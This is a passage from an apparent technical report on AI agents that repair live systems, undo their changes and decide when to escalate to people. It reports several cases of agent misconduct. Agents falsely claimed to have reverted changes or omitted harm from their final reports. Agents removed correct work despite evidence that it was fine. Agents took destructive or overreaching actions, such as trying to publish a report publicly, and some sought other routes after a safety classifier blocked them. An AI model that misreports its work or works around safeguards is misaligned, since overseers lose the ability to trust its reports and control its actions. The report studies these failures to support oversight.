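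A long database job can hold on to parts of the database and make shorter jobs wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting the job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and allowing other transactions in between. Either every step finishes, or the database runs compensating transactions for the steps already taken. For a trip, the steps might be booking a flight, a hotel and a car. If no car is available, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. But another traveller may have seen a full plane in the meantime and given up, and cancelling the booking doesn't notify that person of the free seat.

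*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents, whose steps nobody knows in advance. The RAC software records every tool the agent uses. After an error, it retries if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works backwards through the record and runs the compensating tool for each step, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can specify these pairs, or RAC can ask a language model to find them.

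In simulated customer service for a telecom company, RAC succeeded in 99% of runs and an ordinary agent in 45%. SagaLLM, which uses a language model to plan the work and its compensations beforehand, succeeded in all of them but fully completed only 2%. It mostly handed the customer to a person, which could also count as success. A clean handover is a good result for a repair agent, but a system that almost always hands over saves little work.

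The researchers also wrote a harder test, the "Grand Rollback", in which an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one, and the ordinary agent in none. With OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.4, all three systems failed every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, since a system that works half the time would fail three in a row one time in eight, but the failures show that even two simple cancellations were not reliable.

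RAC's riskiest assumption is that a tool has no side effects if the software can't find a compensating tool for it. This is reasonable for a tool that prints text on a screen, but the most destructive actions are also the least likely to have a compensating tool. If an agent deleted the only copy of a database and then hit an error, RAC could undo everything else and treat the deletion as harmless.

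Perera and colleagues chose this assumption because stopping at every unknown tool would interrupt a lot of normal work. Waghmare and Sufi assume the opposite, treating an unknown action as irreversible until someone classifies it. When they applied their rules to 1,209 harmless recorded runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That many requests seems reasonable on a live system, as long as people still read them.

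Delaying an outside effect is often better than compensating for it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. If the check fails, no message has gone out, so none needs correcting. But an agent can't hold back an action if its next step needs the reply, as when it has to book a flight to get the confirmation number.

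### When later steps depend on the one that failed

Compensating for one step may not be enough if later steps have used its result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a free time in three people's calendars and sends them invitations, but one of the calendars it read was out of date. The software can easily repeat the search, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new search may not find that the same time is free.

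The DART system returns to an earlier point in a task only if four conditions hold. It must be able to identify which step failed, the work up to the earlier point must be complete enough to hand on, repeating the work from there must not reopen unrelated steps, and the rules on outside effects must allow going back. DART also won't go back if a later step that must stay in place has already used the failed step's output. If it can't go back, it runs the whole task again.

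The researchers tested DART on navigation, form-filling and diagnosis tasks in which going back too far would discard work that had to be kept. Returning to the start of the failed step never worked. DART succeeded in every case and typically repeated only one or two actions. Rerunning the whole task also succeeded but typically repeated 16 to 29 actions. In a wider audit of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers judged all 47 decisions correct. Because the audit included only 35 allowed recoveries, the true share that are unsafe could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

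Running the whole task again is unsafe in Yang and colleagues' own example, though they call it "always safe but wasteful". A second run would send new invitations while the old ones stayed in people's calendars. A live incident also can't start again from the beginning. DART relies on people to define the steps and permitted effects beforehand, which is hard when an agent improvises the repair during the incident. When DART would block a local undo during a live repair, the agent should escalate.

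### What to check after an agent reports an undo

An agent's message that it has undone a change isn't evidence that it has. In the Claude Code case, the agent reported a revert, but the change was still in place. A separate program or a person should compare the live state with the checkpoint on every machine the agent changed, because at Knight Capital one server out of eight was enough to start the losses.

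If the state matches the checkpoint perfectly, the next step is to check whether other people's work is missing. Orders, edits and configuration changes made since the checkpoint should still be there, unless they depended on the change the agent reversed. The best place to look for them is a log kept outside the restored system, because the undo may have erased the system's own record.

Effects outside the system need a separate list. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a tool whose undo screen shows which steps it can reverse and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for. A repair agent should include a similar list whenever it escalates. Someone should also check each compensation where it should have taken effect, for example by confirming that the refund has arrived or that the old password no longer works.

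A successful undo also brings back the original fault, so the incident is still open. The alerts that were active at the checkpoint should normally return. If they don't, the fault may have cleared by itself, but the undo may also be incomplete or the monitoring may have stopped working. Even when everything looks right, the checkpoint and any files the agent moved to backup storage should stay in place until slower problems have had time to appear. For a monthly payroll system, that means at least until the next payday.

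## Controlled tests of AI agents that repair failures

An undo helps after a repair goes wrong, but an agent first has to decide whether to make the repair. Researchers study this decision by deliberately breaking a test service and letting an agent try to fix it.

### How a repair test works

Researchers install an application on a few computers, and a program sends it requests as customers would. They record how the healthy application behaves, then inject a fault, such as a slow network connection, a memory leak or a wrong setting. The agent receives alerts, logs and a set of tools, and usually has a time limit. Another program then scores the result.

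*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIOpsLab benchmark accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and that ITBench accepts it if the alert has cleared. An agent might pass both by throwing away a queue of customers' orders. The paper's own test keeps traffic running for three minutes after the agent finishes and measures speed and errors. It also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent left protected data intact and changed only what it was allowed to change. But each run ends in a pass or a fail, so a repair that leaves the service slightly slow scores the same as one that destroys its data.

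Some published figures also allow an agent more chances than it would get in an incident. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's tasks, counting a task as solved if any of five separate runs solved it. In a live incident, a failed first attempt changes the system the second attempt must repair.

Test clusters are also simpler than live systems. They run dozens of services rather than thousands, and no engineers or other automation are changing the same machines. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) notes that tests that let agents modify a running cluster have presented one fault episode at a time, and it proposes a test that runs continuously, with overlapping faults. Most of these differences make the agent's job easier, so a good result in a test cluster is weaker evidence about live systems than a bad result.

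The tests also rarely give agents credit for leaving a system alone. Fu and colleagues confirmed that doing nothing fails all of their tasks. This is a sensible way to check that each fault is real, but it also means that an agent isn't penalized for always acting. They compared six other tests in which agents repair running systems, and only AIOpsLab includes any cases where changing nothing is correct.

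### Choosing whether to act

Dai and colleagues trained a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, that could carry out one of 12 repairs, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing. To produce the training data, they injected 11 kinds of fault, such as lost network packets or a wrong clock, each into a single service of a 41-service test application. The 1,664 fault events produced 8,320 records of decisions.

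Before the policy carries out a repair, it estimates three risks and compares each with its own limit:

- Blast radius is estimated from a map of which services depend on one another and from how earlier repairs spread through it.
- Reversibility is the predicted chance of rolling the repair back within a set time.
- Uncertainty is how much five separately trained models disagree about the outcome, which tends to be high when the situation is unlike anything in the training data.

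If a repair exceeds any one limit, the policy rejects it, however likely it is to work.

The paper's example is a choice between restarting a database and clearing a cache. Each has a 70% chance of success, so a policy based only on success would rank them equally. But the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. A failed restart may disturb most of the application and be hard to undo, whereas a failed attempt to clear the cache does little harm.

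Separate limits can also block risky repairs that a limit on the average score would allow. When the payment service lost part of its network connection, the runbook (a fixed list of repairs for each kind of fault) called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart scored 0.52 for blast radius, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The policy rejected it because the irreversibility score was above the limit of 0.55. The three scores average only about 0.50, so a single limit of 0.55 on the average would have allowed the restart. The policy drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

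| Method | Decisions escalated | Incidents resolved | False remediation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 0% | 72.4% | 0.214 |
| Runbook | 0% | 76.1% | 0.183 |
| Learned policy without risk limits | 49.5% | 77.8% | 0.138 |
| Risk limits with a fixed escalation threshold | 43.8% | 77.9% | 0.124 |
| Full gated policy | 36.5% | 78.6% | 0.112 |

The learned policy without risk limits escalated almost half of its decisions and still had a higher false remediation rate than the gated policy, so it must often have escalated the wrong ones. When Dai and colleagues adjusted the learned methods so that each escalated about 34% of decisions, the gated policy's false remediation rate was 0.114, and the others' ranged from 0.138 to 0.148. This is good evidence that the risk limits do more than make the policy escalate more often.

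The comparison with the runbook is less convincing because Dai and colleagues don't state what the rate is a share of. Suppose it is a share of all decisions. The gated policy escalated 36.5 of every 100, which leaves at most 63.5 repairs, and 11.2 of those were false remediations:

11.2 ÷ 63.5 ≈ 17.6%

The runbook always acted, and 18.3% of its repairs were false remediations. If the gated policy's false-remediation rate also counts cases where it made no repair, its repairs were hardly safer than the runbook's, and it did less harm mainly because it made fewer of them. If the rate covers only the repairs carried out, the policy's repairs were much safer.

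Escalating more is worthwhile if people then do better than the agent would have, but the experiment can't show whether they do. Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved if a person fixed it after an escalation, yet they describe no human participants. The decisions in the training data came from a simulated operator, which usually chose a repair that suited the fault but chose at random a quarter of the time. Those random choices are useful for training because they show what happens after a bad repair. Real engineers avoid repairs that look dangerous, so a company's own logs would contain far fewer of them.

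The limit on harm wasn't firm either. The measured false remediation rate was 0.112 when the target was 0.10, and 0.078 when the target was 0.05. An operator who can tolerate a 5% rate would therefore have to set a lower target and measure the result.

The policy also escalates less when the on-call engineers are busy, and it escalated only 2.8% of decisions at a load of 0.8 on the paper's scale. This interrupts the engineers less, but they are often busy because something large and unfamiliar has failed, which is when an agent most needs help. Dai and colleagues don't report the false remediation rate at high load, which would be the most useful number to add.

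### Rehearsing a repair in a copy

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that tests repairs in a simplified copy of an application before acting on the real one. A language model proposes several repairs, choosing from five permitted types such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration. GuardedAct tries each one in the copy, where stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of measurements, and estimates how far any damage would spread over the next minute. It then carries out the repairs it judges safe and sends the rest to a person.

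In a test of GuardedAct, researchers injected five kinds of fault into a social-network application, 100 times each. When the language model acted directly, 25.6% of the services that had been healthy got worse after the repair, compared with 5.2% under GuardedAct. The share of incidents that recovered within five minutes rose from 64% to 87.4% with GuardedAct, though rehearsing each repair added about eight seconds. GuardedAct sent 35% of repairs to a person.

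Restricting the language model to the five types of repair, with no copy to rehearse on and no escalation, accounted for more than half of the improvement, cutting the damage from 25.6% to 14.2%. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) combined a restricted set of actions with a second agent that reviewed each plan. In simulation, agents with unrestricted command-line tools caused harm in 77% of incidents, compared with 4% for the restricted and reviewed agents. The simulation estimated harm by following each action's effects along a map of the services, so it would miss anything absent from the map. But restricted agents caused no observed harm when the researchers injected faults into running test applications.

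GuardedAct's rule for acting alone has a flaw. The system calculates a "rollback confidence" for each repair and carries it out if the result is at least 0.6:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's blast radius in the rehearsal, Bₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is a fixed score for how easily that type of repair can be reversed. For a configuration rollback, r is 0.90. Because B can't exceed Bₘₐₓ, a rollback's confidence never falls below 0.90, and GuardedAct always approves it, even if it disables every service in the rehearsal. The rollback at RBS shows how dangerous it can be to assume that rollbacks are safe. For a restart, r is 0.10, so GuardedAct sends a restart to a person if it has the largest blast radius of the proposed repairs, even when it would disturb almost nothing.

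Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, which lets most repairs through, raised the recovery rate to 94%, but removing the gate lowered it by 14 to 20 percentage points. Recovery took about a minute on average, which leaves little time for a person to review anything, and Cai and colleagues don't explain how the reviews worked. They acknowledge that they tested only one application and five faults, and that a repair aimed at the wrong service can look safe in the copy.

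### Agents that clean up after themselves

An agent may also have to repair damage it caused. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives agents written rules for this. Each rule names the tool that triggers a check, describes the accident to look for, and explains how to contain it and recover. In one example, an agent in a simulated home pours coffee onto a television that is on. The rule tells the agent to turn the television off and then clean up the spill. The agent abandons its original task and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat.

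The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researchers gave them tasks designed to cause accidents. The agent in a simulated home repaired 92% of its accidents, and the agent using a web browser repaired 98%. When Xiao and colleagues removed the recovery instructions and let the agents work out their own repairs, the rates fell to 81% and 77%, and each repair took about a third longer. This supports the concern that an agent does worse when it has to plan its repair during the incident. But a failed repair isn't necessarily harmful, and the paper doesn't report how many made the accident worse.

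The high success rates leave out the hardest cases. A third agent, which wrote and ran computer code, had 567 accidents across 25 categories. Xiao and colleagues scored its repairs for only 122 of them, in seven categories, because they judged the other categories irreversible. The agent repaired all 122. The excluded categories include deleting sensitive files and posting sensitive files online. A company would care most about those, and the best an agent can do about them is to stop and tell someone.

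The researchers had no competing system to compare with, and they judged the outcomes by hand. The agents raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons, so it may have had few chances to raise one. When a language model wrote the rules instead of a person, some of the rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

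### Stopping once the repair is in place

An agent can find the right repair and still fail. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials of ten models on 20 tasks, with an hour for each attempt. Overall, 35% of the trials passed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% at its most successful setting.

Agents typically made their first correct change within about three minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. The failures were of two main kinds:

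- In 340 trials, the agent announced that it had finished while the service was still outside its normal range. Some repairs needed more time to take effect, for example because a queue was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent hadn't cleared up.
- In 329 trials, the agent failed a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe these agents as "undoing their own success". This is a fair description of the 38 that set a connection limit correctly and then raised it too far. It fits less well for the 145 that moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, which sounds more like an incomplete repair.

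Agents that made no further changes after a complete repair passed 70% of the time, while those that kept making changes passed 53% of the time. Leaving a good repair alone may have caused the difference, but an agent is also more likely to keep working when the service still looks unhealthy. Agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct change also did better than those that took at least five minutes, but this finding has the same problem. Randomly assigning some agents to wait without making changes would help separate these explanations.

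More reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly. Across the eight models with five effort settings, it rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost of a trial more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues cite another study, R2Act, in which between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. A third test, DBA-Bench, is one of the few that compare automated systems with people. Human database administrators repaired 93.4% of its scenarios safely, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. These results come from one kind of database and are little evidence of how the same people would do on an unfamiliar system.

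### When the right answer is to leave things alone

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) directly tests agents' restraint. In each of its 365 tasks, part of a system is working correctly but is wrongly blamed for a problem. The agent can find evidence that supports the existing work, but it can't access the facts that would settle the matter. It should leave the work as it is and ask for the missing evidence.

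In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. There is no replacement, so removing it would take down the site's secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised this but removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

Fourteen models were tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol damaged correct work in 48%. When the strongest models caused this damage, they had usually already found the evidence for leaving the work alone. Giving an agent better access to evidence may therefore not be enough to prevent this damage.

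Simple restrictions did much better. One rule barred agents from reversing verified work without new evidence they could check. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, it cut the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%. Software that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed the command a second time, cut the share to 12%. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have had a perfect score. The restrictions might also prevent repairs that are needed. A fair test of judgement would mix true and false accusations and score the agent on both.

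Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built 108 offline copies of reported accidents, including those at Replit and DataTalks.Club. Nearly all had a matching version without the hazard that the report blamed. In the copy of the Replit accident, the agent has to fix a bug in an application whose tests use the live database, so running the tests wipes it. Across all the copies, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the versions without the hazard.

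A rule telling the agent to stop when it notices danger would have prevented little of this. The researchers used a language model to review 164 harmful runs by two of the models and found none in which the agent had named the hazard before acting. In 64 of the 164, the agent had already read output that showed the hazard. Adding a warning after each tool's output that stated both the hazard and its consequence was more effective. In the situations where models had most reliably done harm, it cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful runs to 1 in 40, although some other models still did harm about 60% of the time. Writing such a warning also requires someone to know about the hazard in advance.

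Requiring a simulated user to approve actions worked better, with none of the five models causing harm in a combined 135 runs. The simulated user approved only what the task called for, though, and real people make mistakes. Requiring approval also reduced the share of tasks that one of the models, GPT-5.6-luna, finished from 40% to 26%.

Wang and colleagues got more reassuring results when they ran ten of the copies through two finished products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. In the copy of the Replit incident, both asked for permission because of the code freeze. Neither did any harm in nine of the ten copies, including the one based on DataTalks.Club. In every run of the remaining copy, both copied only empty placeholders for files and then deleted the files themselves. With three runs per copy, a product that does harm a third of the time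 would still have a 30% chance of doing none in all three runs.

Two of the 108 copies came from incidents in which the main harm came from an agent's attempt to recover from an error. The five models caused harm in only one of about 30 runs, which may mean that current models have stopped making these particular mistakes. But public reports often omit the earlier conversation and tool output that led to the harmful step, and a long repair that goes wrong depends on that history more than a single bad command does.

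The agents' own reports were unreliable in these tests as well. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. An engineer who took over with only that message would often not have known to look for damage.

### Staying with a failing course of action

People sometimes stick with a bad decision because they made it. Organisational researchers call this escalation of commitment, which is nearly the opposite of what this report means by escalation. Staw demonstrated it in 1976. His participants played a company's financial executive and divided research money between two divisions, then did so again after learning how the first investment had turned out. They were most likely to keep backing a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

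Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the same task and found no such effect. When the division the model had first chosen did badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million. When a predecessor had made the choice, it gave $5.18 million. Staw's participants had given more when the failed choice was their own. As an adviser, the model never supported an executive's plan to put more into a failing division.

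Other versions of the experiment gave very different results. Barkett and colleagues report that when two copies of the model discussed the second investment, the copies stuck with the failing division 46% of the time if one was in charge and 99% of the time if they were equals. These figures are inconsistent with the paper's overall average of 0.487, since the two groups' average shares, 0.462 and 0.992, would combine to about 0.73. If the result is correct, it is worrying for repair systems that use several agents.

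In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. This version had no comparison group without these pressures. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division, so the model may simply have played the part it was given.

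*CogBias* (2026) cites another contrary finding, by Malberg and colleagues in 2024, that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent, even if stopping had the higher expected value. The results may differ because of the models or the wording. None of these experiments involved repairing anything.

In tests by Mao and colleagues, some agents faced a false accusation about work they had just completed and checked, while others faced one about earlier work they had taken over with saved evidence. Agents accused over their own work resisted with evidence about seven percentage points less often, although the average harm was nearly the same in both groups. This is some evidence that the agents were not overly attached to their own work, since attachment should have made them defend it more. They may have been too ready to give in, but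 the two groups had different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

Staw's design would also work for repair agents. Researchers could let an agent make two unsuccessful repairs, then give the half-repaired system and the full log to a new copy of the same model. If the original agent tried variations of its first idea more often than the new copy did, that would be evidence that its earlier choices made it persist. The experiment would also show whether handing a failing repair to a fresh agent helps when no person is available.

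## Calculating when to stop and escalate

An agent that finds a fault can try to repair it or call a person immediately. The damage continues while the person gets started, but a failed repair can add to it. A simple model shows when the agent's attempt is worth the risk.

### When a first attempt pays

Suppose an incident costs r dollars a minute, and a person would take T minutes to fix it once the agent calls. The agent's own attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, it adds harm H, and the agent then calls the person, who still needs T minutes.

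Calling at once costs rT. Trying first costs rt for the attempt, plus H + rT if the attempt fails. Trying first is therefore cheaper on average when

rt + (1 − p)(H + rT) < rT

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (H + rt) ÷ (H + rT)

If the incident costs $100 a minute, a person needs 30 minutes and the agent needs two, the threshold depends heavily on the harm a failure would do:

| Harm added by a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
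|---|---|
| $0 | 0.07 |
| $500 | 0.20 |
| $3,000 | 0.53 |
| $100,000 | 0.97 |

If the damage has stopped growing, r is zero and the threshold is H ÷ H, or 1. Trying first then has no advantage in this model, because acting sooner prevents no further damage. The formula doesn't include damage that has already happened, so an agent that has just deleted 48,000 files has no reason to hurry if no more files are disappearing.

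The agent can also alert the person and start its attempt at the same time. A failure then costs H but no longer delays the person, so the threshold falls to H ÷ (H + r(T − t)). With H at $3,000, the threshold drops only from 0.53 to 0.52 for a two-minute attempt, but from 0.83 to 0.75 for a 20-minute one. An agent should therefore alert someone before starting a long repair, as long as the agent and the person don't change the system at the same time.

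### After a failed attempt

A failed repair is evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. Suppose the agent's diagnosis is right 80% of the time, and a repair works 90% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. In 100 such incidents, the first attempt fixes 72 of the 80 with a right diagnosis and 2 of the 20 with a wrong one, so its chance of success is 74%.

That leaves 26 failures, and the diagnosis was right in only 8 of them. A second attempt based on the same diagnosis would fix about 9 of the 26:

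(8 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.1) ÷ 26 ≈ 0.35

With H at $3,000, the threshold is 0.53, so the agent should try once and then escalate. The first attempt saves $1,240 on average compared with escalating immediately, but a second would cost about $1,120 more than escalating.

This assumes that the second attempt is a different repair for the same diagnosis. Running the same command again would probably do worse. A better diagnosis could justify another attempt, but it should rest on new information, such as another measurement, because a language model can almost always produce another explanation of the old evidence.

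### People who are slow, busy or wrong

At night, a person may take eight hours to respond. The threshold for the same repair then falls to 0.06, and a second attempt is clearly worthwhile. Every later attempt is worthwhile too, because in the model a repair has a 10% chance of working even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the agent would keep trying until morning. In reality, a repair that has failed three times is unlikely to work the fourth time, and each failure may leave the system harder to fix. Owners who can't arrange a quick response therefore need a fixed limit on attempts, but having someone on call would be better.

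Busy engineers also take longer, which is a reasonable argument for escalating to them less, as Dai and colleagues' policy does. But the incident keeping them busy may also be one the agent has never encountered. If T doubles to 60 minutes, the threshold falls from 0.53 to 0.36. If the agent's chance of success also falls, from 0.74 to 0.30, it should still escalate.

People make mistakes too, as the GitLab engineer did. If the person has a one-in-ten chance of adding $20,000 of harm, the average cost of calling rises from $3,000 to $5,000. Replacing rT with this figure lowers the threshold to 0.40. A failed attempt by the agent can also make the person's job harder. If it adds 15 minutes to their work, the harm grows by $1,500 and the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.63.

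### When the agent's estimates are wrong

Overconfidence matters most when a failure would be expensive. Suppose a failed repair would add $100,000 in costs, and the agent estimates a 98% chance of success when the true figure is 90%. The agent calculates that trying the repair first would cost $2,260 on average, less than the $3,000 cost of calling for help, but the true average is $10,500.

The agent's stated confidence is weak evidence for a number this important. A record of similar repairs is better, but it has to be long. To be 95% sure that a repair's success rate is above the 0.97 threshold, the agent's owners would need about 110 successes in a row.

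Limits on harm can help when the diagnosis is wrong. When Dai and colleagues replaced 10% of the diagnoses in their test with random ones, the false remediation rate rose from 0.112 to 0.128. With 30% replaced, it rose to 0.151. The policy's risk limits still applied regardless of the diagnosed cause.

H is often harder to estimate than p. Suppose 99 out of 100 failures of a repair cost $500 each, and the other destroys a database worth $1 million. The average harm is about $10,500, so the threshold is 0.79, not 0.20. An agent with a record of a few dozen repairs has probably never encountered the kind of failure that contributes most to H.

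The average cost of a failed repair may be infinite. Suppose half of all failures cost $1,000, a quarter cost $2,000, an eighth cost $4,000, and so on. Each possibility adds $500 to the average, so the average has no limit, and an attempt would be justified only if success were certain.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either act or abstain. Acting has a limited possible gain but an unlimited possible loss, which grows as situations become less familiar. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts the first time, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where acting has proved harmful. If every situation is far outside the region, they conclude that the agent should always abstain, because it has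 no safe way to learn.

The model treats abstaining as harmless, whereas a real incident keeps doing damage while the agent waits. A company's losses also have some upper limit. In practice, it is better to reduce H beforehand than to try to guess it. If the agent cannot touch the backups and someone has tested restoring from them, recovering a lost database takes hours of work and loses only some recent data.

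### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Besides acting or calling someone, the agent can wait and learn more. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying decisions such as whether to build on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced what became known as quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't mind risk.

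When a full disk causes an outage, for example, an agent could end it by deleting old backups. There is a 90% chance that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them saves $10,000. Otherwise they hold the only good copy of some records, and deleting them causes a net loss of $40,000. Checking takes ten minutes and costs $1,000 in further downtime.

On average, deleting the backups is worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $40,000 = $5,000. An agent that looks only at this average will delete them now, because waiting would cost $1,000 in downtime. But if it checks first, it will delete them only when that is safe, which is worth 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 on average. Deleting them now is worth $6,000, including the $1,000 of downtime saved, so checking is better by $3,000. The quasi-option value is $9,000 − $5,000 = $4,000, the difference between deciding later with the information and deciding later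 without it.

If waiting ten minutes for the check costs more than $4,000, the agent should delete the backups at once. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), which provides the two-period model for this example, stresses that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Waiting can also be irreversible. If a fault is overwriting customers' records, the cost of the delay should include the value of the records lost during the check.

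The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that can arrive without the irreversible action from information that only the action provides. The first kind, such as what an agent learns by reading a log or testing a backup, favours waiting. If the only way to find out whether a repair works is to try it, that favours trying part of it, such as rolling back a single server.

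### Asking for help with unfamiliar faults

The threshold formula requires a value for p, but an agent has little basis for estimating it when a fault is new. Some learning theorists study whether an agent can stay safe in such cases by asking for help, and whether it can eventually ask less often.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and, in each one, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. This is much harder than doing well on average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each situation has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them.

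The researchers first prove that the task is impossible in general. If the share of situations in which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, there are cases in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one does not help the agent choose in the others. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most groups.

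The task becomes possible under two main assumptions. Advice about one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the mentor's way of choosing must be simple enough that standard methods could learn it if mistakes were harmless. As the series of situations gets longer, the agent's total risk of catastrophe can then approach the mentor's, while the share of situations in which it asks for advice approaches zero. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is unsafe.

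The algorithm chooses an action and then looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended that same action. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks the mentor. Similarly, before rolling back a database, a repair agent could look for a similar incident in which an engineer chose a rollback. Many past incidents with the same alert would not be enough if engineers had always handled them differently.

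*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next, which is closer to repairing a live system. It proves that the agent's average performance can approach the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often, even though nobody ever resets the environment.

But the rate of asking may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over N situations grows roughly as N raised to the power (2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit for a million situations is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and 530,000 when n is 10. Most incidents would take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how similar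 two situations are. They also acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. Their theory assumes that the mentor answers before any further harm occurs, so it supports asking about unfamiliar faults but can't show how long to wait for an answer.

### Stopping conditions an agent can observe

No agent will know p and H precisely during an incident. Its owners can do the calculation beforehand for each type of repair, and turn the results into conditions that software can check:

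| What the agent or its software observes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The damage is no longer growing | Escalate without attempting a repair |
| Nobody has used this repair in a similar incident | Escalate before acting |
| The next step is irreversible and a useful check is possible | Check first if the delay costs less than the check is worth |
| The result differs from the one the agent predicted in writing | Stop and consider undoing the step |
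| One repair based on this diagnosis has failed | Escalate unless there is new evidence |
| The attempt has passed its time limit | Escalate |
| A safeguard blocks a step | Escalate instead of looking for a way around it |
| Monitoring has failed, or someone else is changing the system | Make no further repairs until this is resolved |

The limit of one failed repair comes from the example with $3,000 of harm. Two or three attempts may be reasonable when the repair is cheap and reversible and the outage is expensive. The written prediction should include a deadline, such as "errors will fall below 1% within three minutes". Without a deadline, an agent can credit its repair for any later improvement, or add a second repair before the first has taken effect.

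Separate software should enforce as many of these conditions as possible, because the re-creations of real accidents showed that agents can't be relied on to notice when they should stop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such check. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews the coding agent's actions before they run and blocks any that look destructive or irreversible. In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do.

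When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limit seems reasonable for ordinary programming, where most blocked steps can wait. It is too lenient for an agent repairing a live database, because the second or third route the agent tries may be dangerous and still get past the classifier.

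### Containing damage after the repair stops

An agent that stops trying to repair a fault can still limit the damage. It can make a database read-only, pause the job that is deleting files, or disconnect a faulty trading system from the market. These actions don't fix the fault, but they lower r while a person starts working on it.

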